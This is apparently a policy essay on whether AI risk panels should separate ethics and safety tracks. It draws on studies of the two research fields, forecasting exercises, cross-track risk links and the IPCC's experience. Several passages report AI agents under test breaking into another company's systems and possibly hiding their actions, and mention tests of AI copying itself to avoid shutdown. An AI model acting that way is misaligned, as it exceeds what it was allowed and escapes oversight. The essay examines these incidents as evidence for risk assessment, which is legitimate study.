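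The panel uses the safety report as a source. Its 386 references list the 2026 edition twice and the First Key Update once. It cites the 2026 edition in seven places, including for a definition of alignment problems and for the claim that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It also borrowed the term "evidence dilemma". A reader who finds the same idea in both reports may think the two panels reached it independently, when one took it from the other.

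This is far from general overreliance, but biological weapons come close to the case that Pouget and colleagues warned about. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, and that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It gives no source for this, and the only reference it attaches to any statement about biological threats is the safety report's First Key Update. The UN panel therefore adds almost nothing here to what the safety report's team had found, and its agreement shouldn't count as a second opinion.

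There is less sign of pressure to harmonise. The two bodies define loss of control differently and give different accounts of manipulation, which would be odd if Bengio were imposing a common position. Neither delayed the other's publication. So far, the bodies have been too loosely connected to ensure that at least one of them covers each subject, but closely enough connected to make their agreement less informative. A memorandum listing which body covers which subjects would help prevent gaps without making agreement even less informative. To make agreement more informative, the UN panel could mark the findings it takes from the safety report and say whether its own members checked the underlying studies.

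The overlap extends to the third assessment of 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored the Carnegie and Oxford proposal, informally reviewed the 2026 safety report and co-led the World Internet Conference's assessment. Malcolm Murray led a chapter of the safety report and also contributed to the conference's assessment. Few people know this field well enough to write such reports, so a new body will probably have to recruit from the existing ones, and its judgement may not be independent of theirs even if its mandate is separate.

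### The UK institute that dropped bias

National bodies can lose a topic in the same way. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and its early plans included effects on society such as bias. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

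The government kept in the institute's remit the harms that it could treat as matters of crime or national security, so here too the division was not between present and future harms. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present-day harms, and the institute set up a new team to study criminal misuse of AI jointly with the Home Office. Bias was left out because it did not fit either category, however well documented it was.

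The change came about two weeks after experts told governments, in the first full safety report, that the evidence of bias was growing. There is no direct evidence that the institute's new remit influenced the decision to drop bias from the next edition, though one might suspect it because the institute runs most of the report's secretariat. Bengio attributes the narrower scope to consultation and to the UN panel, and the writers had full discretion over the content.

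The government's announcement did not name a body to take over the work on bias. Two British regulators already had some responsibility for the problem. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the law against discrimination, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, which limits how organisations may use personal data in automated decisions. Both can act against an employer or a public authority that uses a biased system, but they usually learn of the system after someone has used it on people. The institute, by contrast, had the staff and the access to companies needed to test the most advanced models before their release.

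Internationally, the subject passed to the UN panel, which covered it in a few short passages. Each decision had a reasonable explanation. The institute wanted a clear focus, the safety report was meant to avoid duplication, and the UN panel had little time. Before dropping a topic, a body should get another body to agree in writing to cover it and to set a date for its first findings. The first body should keep a short section on the topic until those findings appear.

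## Does separation reduce conflict between ethics and safety researchers?

Supporters of separate tracks expect them to reduce conflict between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, but they can mean three things by that. They may hope for fewer clashes over wording in meetings and fewer stalled drafts. They may hope that researchers will stop attacking each other's work in open letters and the press. Or they may hope that experts from both communities will give more similar answers about how likely or how serious a risk is.

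A panel can reduce one kind of conflict without reducing the others. Separation reduces friction in meetings almost automatically, because the two groups rarely meet. But it may increase public hostility if one community thinks its risks got too little space, as happened with the EU's code of practice. It also gives experts fewer chances to hear arguments that might bring their judgements closer.

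The closest studies examine research papers, co-authorship, survey participants and forecasters. None compares AI panels that split their work with panels that did not, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests that separation can keep meetings calm, but gives little reason to expect less public hostility or closer agreement.

### Two fields that mostly ignore each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish compartmentalized coexistence, in which the two sides keep separate agendas, from three other ways researchers deal with the divide. In radical confrontation, they try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they don't engage with its arguments. In critical bridging, they state their disagreements openly and look for problems they can work on together.

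They measured how common each mode is in their 3,555 papers. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main ethics conferences, and 1,780 were safety papers from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, read the papers and gave each one two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, from never mentioning them (1) to making them the central topic (4). The integration score measures how far a paper combines the two fields' ideas. A paper that stays within one field, or treats the other purely as an opponent, gets 1, and a paper with a joint framework that serves both fields gets 4. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the two scores together determine the mode.

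| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online. Of the rest, 95.4% were disengaged. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for example by arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack. Safety papers were about twice as likely to coexist and nearly twice as likely to bridge. They bridge more often mainly because they mention the other field more often (40% do, compared with 25% of ethics papers). Among papers that mention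 the other field, around 5% on each side bridge.

The small groups depend heavily on the model's accuracy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked it by scoring 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but their scores were no longer independent of the model's.

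They also checked only 100 of the disengaged papers. If 1% of all the disengaged papers belonged in another mode, that would be 34 papers, more than the entire confronting group. Such an error would not change the finding that most papers ignore the divide, but it might invalidate the comparisons among the rarer modes.

The word "disengagement" makes the main result sound worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they count any paper that never mentions the other field as disengaged. An engineer who writes about making image recognition more robust has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. Most of the 95.4% probably reflects ordinary specialisation rather than hostility.

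The 32 confronting papers make up less than 1% of the total, but this doesn't show that hostility is rare. Researchers conducted much of the 2023 dispute in open letters, newspapers and social media posts, which the study doesn't cover. Papers also go through editing and often peer review, which tend to remove insults.

Compartmentalized coexistence is the mode most like a panel with two tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, sort the contents of the 163 rarer papers into 15 themes. One theme, the anticipation of catastrophe and disputes over how to frame it, came up in 44% of the bridging papers and 44% of the confronting papers, but in only 21% of the coexisting ones. This suggests that researchers who coexist peacefully may do so partly by avoiding the most disputed subject. However, the difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number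 of comparisons, and nobody checked this model's sorting against independent human judgement.

The same analysis offers some encouragement to an organiser who wants the two sides to talk, because researchers who engage with the other field seem to disagree less about individual risks than one would expect from the public debate. The model recorded 1,254 instances in which a paper discussed a particular risk or remedy. The paper endorsed it in 71% of them, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and contested it in only 1.4%.

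Judging panels from papers is risky, because authors choose their own subjects and can leave out whatever they find unpersuasive, while a panel's members have to approve or at least tolerate a shared summary. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, but claim only that it is valuable for some shared research problems. They accept that coexistence or even confrontation may work better where bridging would weaken the governance of AI.

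### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship comes closer to showing who is used to working together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection.

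Of the collaborations studied, 83.1% stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. If researchers had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one.

The true divide is probably narrower. The three percentages exactly fit a calculation with only two groups, safety and ethics, yet Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of the 4,564 authors as mixed. The method also inflates the result because coauthors each get part of their label from the paper they share, so they tend to look like members of the same field even if they came from different ones.

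Other results are also less stark than the 83.1% figure. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if the labels were random. But such a chain connected only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs. By this measure, ethics researchers are on average slightly further from each other than from safety researchers, perhaps because ethics research consists of many small, scattered groups.

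They also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so this dependence mostly reflects the structure of the whole network rather than the divide between the fields.

The most useful finding for a panel's organiser may be that there are 2,328 mixed authors, so it should be possible to find experts who can follow both tracks. Keywords are weak evidence of expertise, though, so an organiser would still have to read the candidates' work.

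Both studies describe fields that have had separate venues for years, and this did not prevent the public dispute of 2023, though the dispute might have been worse if the two communities had met more often. The separation is also hard to end. Roytburg and Miller note that even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the subjects together, tends to put them in separate tracks when it invites papers.

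### Does attention to one kind of risk cost the other?

The case for guaranteeing each track its own space depends partly on the belief that attention to one set of risks takes attention away from the other. If that belief is false, better information might ease the dispute without any separation.

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and preregistered their hypotheses. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants saw five headlines about existential risks,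 five about immediate risks or five about benefits, except for a control group that saw none.

Headlines about existential risk did what one would expect to people's views of existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The test of the distraction claim is what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate risks:

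| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | Not comparable | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the increase of 0.18 is statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction claim. The drop of 0.42 narrowly misses the usual threshold. It would support the claim if it were real, but it did not appear in the larger third study. Half of the participants in the second study were British and none in the third were, so the repetition was not exact. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a slightly weaker claim than the one in their title.

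Participants in every group rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them. Five alarming headlines did not change that order. The public therefore seems able to worry about both kinds of risk at once, though the survey doesn't show whether this lasts.

Experts, by contrast, have spent years forming their views, and some depend on one kind of risk for their jobs and reputations. A few headlines would hardly affect them, but a decision about who leads a chapter might. The experiments also cannot show the effects of months of news coverage, which may influence what problems editors and politicians take up.

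Funding may work differently again, because a survey participant can give the highest score to every risk, but a foundation that spends its whole budget on AI safety has nothing left for AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers think existential risk draws away money, students and influential posts, while some safety researchers dispute that the imbalance exists. Settling this would require data on grants over time, rather than survey ratings, to estimate whether new money for one field came out of the other's share or enlarged the total.

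An expert panel has limited pages and seats. Giving ethics and safety researchers fixed shares of both can prevent fights over every page, but the two communities may fight over the shares instead.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Perhaps the best argument for separation is that the two communities can be useful without settling their deepest disagreements. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law to describe people agreeing on what to do without settling why. They recommend this approach when a practical problem is urgent and a disagreement seems impossible to resolve soon. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way, without a common philosophy.

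Ethics and safety researchers have several opportunities to cooperate on AI. A researcher who worries about surveillance today and one who worries that a future regime could use AI to make its values permanent can both support limits on tools that steer people's behaviour. Both groups also have reasons to combat AI-generated disinformation, regulate military AI and encourage scientists to think about misuse before they publish.

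Stix and Maas do not propose separate tracks. They wrote partly because they feared fragmentation, and they warn that policymakers may treat a divided community as a set of interest groups. One of their examples is nanotechnology, where a public argument between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to shared policy goals and helped prepare the 1972 arms control treaty. These are selected cases, and the treaty had many other causes.

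Their idea nevertheless supports a kind of separation in which each track keeps its own reasons and values, and both sign a short list of measures. The two tracks could do this without deciding how much future generations matter compared with people who face discrimination now. Stix knew the practical difficulties, since she coordinated the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group while she worked on the paper.

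Most assessment panels don't recommend measures, so their members can't avoid a dispute about which risk is graver by agreeing on a remedy. That approach suits bodies that write rules, such as the EU code's drafters. Assessment panels can use it in a more limited way, by agreeing on what evidence to collect. For example, researchers can all want companies to report incidents while expecting the reports to show very different things.

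Stix and Maas name three weaknesses of such agreements. They can break down suddenly when AI changes, because nobody has worked out their limits. They can be so vague that they amount to a call for "responsible" AI and lead to no action. And they can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a better policy. The last weakness is the most serious for a divided panel, since members who never meet can't have that conversation. Stix and Maas regard the approach as a stopgap and think deeper debate is necessary in the long run.

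### Two tracks but more than two camps

Bristow and colleagues object to the two stereotypes because researchers disagree on many questions. These include whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether talk of extinction helps those companies. Someone's answer to one question doesn't reliably predict the others. Security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people from the world's poorer countries often fit neither stereotype.

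A security specialist might consider AI-assisted cyberattacks urgent, extinction very unlikely and open models mostly beneficial. If a panel asks her to choose between an "ethics" track and a "safety" track, either choice will misrepresent her views and may encourage her to adopt those of the group she joins.

Bristow and colleagues point out that ideological sorting, the political science term for people separating into groups by their views, makes destructive conflict more likely. When people hold mixed views, each group has members who can tell the others that an outside argument is worth considering. Bristow and colleagues call these members "surprising validators", and a panel that sorts its members by camp has fewer of them in each track.

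In research on teams, a faultline is a dividing line along which several differences between members coincide. Suppose that a panel's ethics experts are mainly lawyers and social scientists, its safety experts are mainly computer scientists, and each group has its own conferences. Putting the ethics experts in the present-day track and the safety experts in the speculative track adds another difference along the same line. Faultline theory suggests that members would then become more loyal to their subgroup, and that the two subgroups would have more trouble writing a joint summary. An organiser can weaken the faultline by putting some lawyers in the speculative track and some computer scientists in the present-day one. However, the theory concerns teams in general, and experts who meet for only a few months may not become as attached to their subgroup.

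A panel can still divide the work. Bristow and colleagues suggest that institutions can resolve differences over priorities by making different teams responsible for different concerns. They object to sorting people by camp, but a panel can sort risks by subject without doing that. For example, it could ask a researcher who studies discrimination to help assess the concentration of power.

### What happens when opponents work together

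Separation would reduce conflict between the two groups only if contact makes it worse. The evidence from adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with conflicting theories design and run a study together, gives little support to that assumption. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars who took part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, but conflicts were rare and usually minor. One team avoided arguments by leaving the analysis to a neutral co-author. Few scholars abandoned their original theory, but many better understood when it applied.

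These results are probably too favourable. Isch and colleagues approached 87 people, but none of those who took part had abandoned such a project. The participants had also volunteered to work with their opponents, whereas a government or a scientific society chooses a panel's members. Even so, if the friction is usually minor, a panel gains little by separating people to avoid it.

The closest test on AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting, and two experts on the subject. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. The two groups read, discussed and looked for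 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds, most of them answerable by 2030.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
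| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' forecasts hardly converged, and many participants who did change theirs gave reasons other than the discussions. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. But the institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

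The disagreement came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Similarly, in an earlier and larger exercise reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments over four months, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

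The sceptics were not AI ethics researchers, so the 2023 project provides little evidence about what would happen if participants also disagreed about justice or whose harms should come first. The concerned group came through referrals from the wider effective altruism movement and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and may have been more worried than AI safety researchers in general. The forecasts are also more than three years old. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds, and in 2026 AI agents under test broke into other companies' systems. The same people might well give higher estimates today.

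If months of discussion barely change experts' estimates, separating the experts loses little agreement on the numbers, but it may hide what they do agree on. The participants in the 2023 project learned that both groups thought severe harm from AI was a real possibility over the next thousand years, and that much of their disagreement was about when it would come. If each group had written its own report on the risk by 2100, a minister would have read one estimate of about 0.1% and another of about 20%, and might reasonably have concluded that the groups disagreed about whether AI was dangerous at all.

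## How separate tracks miss links between present harms and catastrophes

Experts in two tracks can each describe their risks correctly and still give ministers the wrong overall picture, because a harm in one track may make a harm in the other more likely. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as unconnected. They advised researchers who worry about the long term to follow work on present problems, since the policies, partnerships and lines of research chosen now could greatly affect what happens later. Researchers who study present harms could in turn use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans.

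A cross-track link is a causal or evidential connection between a risk in one track and a risk in another. There are at least four kinds:

- Shared cause: the same condition produces a present-day harm and could later produce a catastrophe.
- Weakened defences: a present-day harm leaves society less able to prevent or survive a catastrophe that comes from elsewhere.
- Accumulation: many smaller harms reinforce each other until a shock causes a collapse.
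- Early evidence: an incident that does little damage shows how likely a much worse one is.

### A shared cause

Suppose several AI companies are racing to release the most capable model, and one cuts its testing from two months to two weeks. Its model gives worse medical advice to people who write in a second language, and nobody notices until patients complain. The company keeps the short schedule for its later models, including one that can act against its developers' intentions. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that competition between states or companies rewards this kind of corner-cutting on safety, and that the outcome could be catastrophic if it continues until someone builds artificial general intelligence.

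The present-day track would report the bad medical advice, and the speculative track would report the danger of losing control. Each would count only some of the harm that longer testing could prevent, so both might underestimate the value of that testing.

Technical weaknesses can also cause both present harms and catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute (2018) named interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) as problems that matter both now and in the longer term. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites interpretability as a case where methods for dealing with social risks developed into methods for dealing with existential ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the two communities merely coexist, one may reinvent concepts and tools the other already has.

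A shared cause is the easiest kind of link to defend, since nobody has to show that a biased chatbot leads to disaster. But problems with the same cause may need different remedies. A test that finds unfair medical advice may provide no evidence about whether an AI agent hides its intentions.

### Weakened defences

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one, whether or not it is an existential risk itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might push them to develop or use nuclear and biological weapons.

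Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply this idea to AI that already exists. One of the causal chains they describe links social media to pandemics. Companies use AI to choose the posts that hold people's attention, which favours angry and emotional content. False claims spread, and people lose trust in political institutions. When a dangerous disease arrives, fewer people wear masks, stay at home or get vaccinated. Conspiracy theories about vaccines circulated throughout the COVID-19 pandemic, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen fear the same reaction to a deadlier virus.

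A present-day track would cover the false claims, and a speculative track would cover the virus. Neither would have to estimate how many more people the virus would kill in a distrustful society.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of such chains. In it, tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk, while AI surveillance affects only one, the rise of a stable repressive regime. They suggest that researchers give particular attention to relations between states, but call these comparisons "speculative at best", because the number of arrows doesn't show how strong each effect is.

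The link from surveillance to existential catastrophe also depends on Ord's definition, which counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives. A panel that defined catastrophe by the number of deaths would rule out this link without looking at the evidence.

### Accumulation

Most writing about existential risk from AI concerns what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a harmful goal, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

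On the decisive path, one system reaches almost every part of society and becomes harder to stop as it gains resources. The accumulative path instead involves many AI systems that each damage some part of society, and the damaged parts then make each other worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, democracies as well as dictatorships use AI to watch their citizens, and criminals hack household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Unstable financial markets collapse, people riot, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments dealing with their own crises can't coordinate a response, and regional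 conflicts grow into larger wars.

Experts on jobs, privacy and deepfakes could each truthfully report that their subject posed no existential threat. Kasirzadeh calls this "the risk fragmentation problem", in which people assess risks under separate frameworks that leave blind spots where risks can build up unnoticed.

The scenario doesn't fully match her hypothesis, though. She argues that even a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the shock in her story is a simultaneous attack on the power supply of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To support the hypothesis, someone would have to show that a healthy society would recover from the attack and a weakened one would not.

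Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic showed how quickly a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She leaves open how to recognise when accumulated damage becomes critical and how to calculate the combined probability, and recommends computer simulations of both. She sees no inherent reason to consider accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, and she may be right, but nobody has established how plausible either is.

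She recommends addressing decisive risks through central oversight of advanced AI development, and accumulative risks through a network of bodies that each watch a particular sector and share data about patterns they notice. Her argument therefore also doesn't imply that one body should assess everything.

### Early evidence

In its first brief, the UN panel examined an incident in which AI agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems. A present-day track that ranked incidents by damage would probably put this one far below a wave of fraud. A speculative track would mainly want to know why it happened. If investigators find that the agents broke a rule they had recognised, experts have reason to expect the same from more capable agents trained in the same way, which may be harder to stop. Experts should then raise their estimate of the risk of losing control of AI.

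The incident doesn't cause the later loss of control. Even if the company repairs its systems, the risk from future agents stays the same unless developers also fix whatever made these agents behave as they did. The evidence can also be reassuring. If investigators trace the incident to one badly configured test, experts should raise their estimate much less, or not at all.

Separate tracks can lose this evidence before anyone interprets it. If the present-day track accepts only documented damage, it will exclude an agent's failed break-in attempt. Investigators who have never thought about loss of control may not record the details that matter most for it, such as whether the agent tried to hide its actions.

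### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how ignoring weakened defences can distort an estimate. Suppose the probability that public trust erodes badly over some period is 0.3. If trust holds, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01. If trust erodes, people respond worse to emergencies, and the probability is 0.04. To get the total, one weights each probability of catastrophe by how likely that situation is:

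0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.019

A speculative track that assumes trust will hold reports 0.01, about half the total. Suppose a government programme cuts the probability of erosion from 0.3 to 0.1.

| | Before the programme | After the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of erosion | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Trust holds and a catastrophe occurs | 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 |
| Trust erodes and a catastrophe occurs | 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012 | 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 |
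| Total probability of catastrophe | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| Figure from the speculative track | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.006, nearly a third, but neither track would report the reduction. The present-day track would record that trust was now less likely to erode, and catastrophe is outside its subject. The speculative track would report 0.01 both times.

Careful forecasters might still get the total right without help from the other track. If they allowed for the chance that trust will erode, they would report 0.019. But unless they broke this number down, readers couldn't tell from it that protecting trust was one way to reduce the risk.

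The benefit also depends heavily on the figure of 0.04, and nobody knows the real equivalent. If erosion raised the probability of catastrophe only to 0.012, the total probability would be 0.0106, and the programme would lower it by just 0.0004. The programme might not lower it at all if erosion and catastrophe merely tended to share a cause, such as a war.

### How much weight the links can bear

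Some proposed links rest on very little evidence. The chain from social media to a failed pandemic response requires AI to spread false claims on a large scale, the claims to reduce trust, distrust to change people's behaviour, and that change to turn an outbreak into a catastrophe. If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a chance of about 6%. The second International AI Safety Report expresses doubts about the scale of AI manipulation, which weakens the case for the first step, though the report did not cover the algorithms that choose which posts people see.

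Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also say little about AI's benefits, although they expect AI to help people plan and coordinate responses to the same dangers. Their diagram therefore shows how AI might add to existential risk, but not whether it increases that risk on balance.

Evidence for a link can also grow. A 2022 paper called it "admittedly speculative" that AI might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. By 2025, several AI companies had taken the possibility seriously enough to add safeguards.

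Many present-day harms matter a great deal without leading to anything worse, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. The medical mistranslations that the UN panel reported could hurt a patient, but they don't endanger humanity. If a panel gave present harms space in proportion to their links with catastrophe, these mistranslations would get almost none. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, says it takes long-term risks seriously. But it argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that superintelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance, an argument that doesn't depend on any link to extinction.

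An organiser can also mention links but not act on them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two communities keep separate agendas, people may invoke the other side's concerns as rhetorical cover while leaving their own work unchanged. For example, a panel could describe discrimination as a step towards social collapse without saying anything about who was refused a job.

### What the climate panel's reports left out

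The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the longest experience of dividing a global risk among groups of experts. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation, or limiting climate change itself. According to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC agrees on set of scientific reports for seventh assessment cycle* (2024), a synthesis report will follow by late 2029, after all three groups have finished. The comparison with AI is loose because the IPCC divides its groups by subject rather than by how certain or severe the harm is. But its experts, like those assessing AI, have to follow chains of events from one group's subject into another's.

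For example, physical scientists estimate how likely the world is to warm by 4 °C, and other experts estimate what that would do to harvests. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the four regions that grow most of the world's maize. The chance of losing more than 10% of production in a given year was 7% at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C. Governments might respond to such losses by banning food exports, which could cause shortages and unrest in other countries.

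Kemp and colleagues complained that researchers had seldom studied how one climate impact sets off another, and had given too little attention even to simple combinations, such as a cyclone that destroys the electricity supply just before a deadly heatwave. They cited a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 9% specifically discussed more extreme health effects or systemic risks such as famine, migration and conflict. They also cited an analysis showing that warming of 3 °C or more gets less coverage in the IPCC's reports than its likelihood justifies. The IPCC estimates an 18% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5 °C.

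To explain these gaps, Kemp and colleagues pointed to the international targets of 1.5 and 2 °C, which drew research towards lower warming, and to climate scientists' habit of avoiding drama, which the IPCC's search for consensus can reinforce. Complex risk assessments are also harder to do. Kemp and colleagues did not blame the three working groups. The IPCC summarises published research, and very few papers covered catastrophic scenarios. A panel with no working groups might well have missed the same links.

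The IPCC does try to connect its groups' subjects. Since 2001, Working Group II has rated five "reasons for concern" at different levels of warming. They include extreme weather, which is already happening, and large, irreversible changes that may come later, so readers can compare present and future risks on one scale. The synthesis report draws on all three groups, but they have already finished their work by the time anyone writing it could notice a missing link.

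A special report on cities, due in March 2027, is probably a better way to find links. In *The IPCC ambitions*, Van den Hurk (2025), a co-chair of Working Group II, describes the plan to show hazards, impacts, adaptation and mitigation together, and notes that this requires strong integration across the groups. A city also gives the experts a concrete subject in common, since the same streets may flood, overheat and need new housing.

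### The call for a report on catastrophe

Kemp and colleagues wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change. None of the IPCC's 14 previous special reports was on extreme or catastrophic outcomes. They suggested broadening an existing proposal for a special report on tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which a system changes abruptly or irreversibly. They hoped the new report would prompt research, as the special report on 1.5 °C of warming had done.

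Governments discussed proposals for special reports in Istanbul in January 2024. Third World Network (2024) reports that the proposals fell into four groups, one of which included tipping points. Many countries wanted a second special report in addition to the one on cities, according to the Quaker United Nations Office, which observes the IPCC's meetings. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024) records that the agreed plan contained only the report on cities. Bomzan and Bose (2024), in *Governments approve IPCC’s Cities Special Report outline after intense negotiations*, confirm that it is the only special report of the current cycle. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* describes how governments at a later session also put off a decision on an expert meeting about tipping points.

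Extreme outcomes have since gained a place in the IPCC's work, though a smaller one than Kemp and colleagues wanted. The IPCC co-sponsored a workshop in Paris in November 2025, which led to WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026). IPCC's *AR7 WGI Chapter outlines* (2026) assign a chapter of the next physical science report to abrupt changes, tipping points and unlikely, high-impact events. The chapter's title limits it to the Earth system, whereas Kemp and colleagues also wanted experts to study the famines, conflicts and financial crises that warming might cause.

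This history supports a dedicated track for catastrophic risks. When one set of reports covered everything, the worst outcomes got less attention than their likelihood justified, and governments then declined to commission a report on them. AI panels may not have this weakness, since critics say the UN's panel gives the worst outcomes too much attention, and both international AI bodies say little about discrimination. Well-documented AI harms may therefore need guaranteed coverage as much as extreme ones do.

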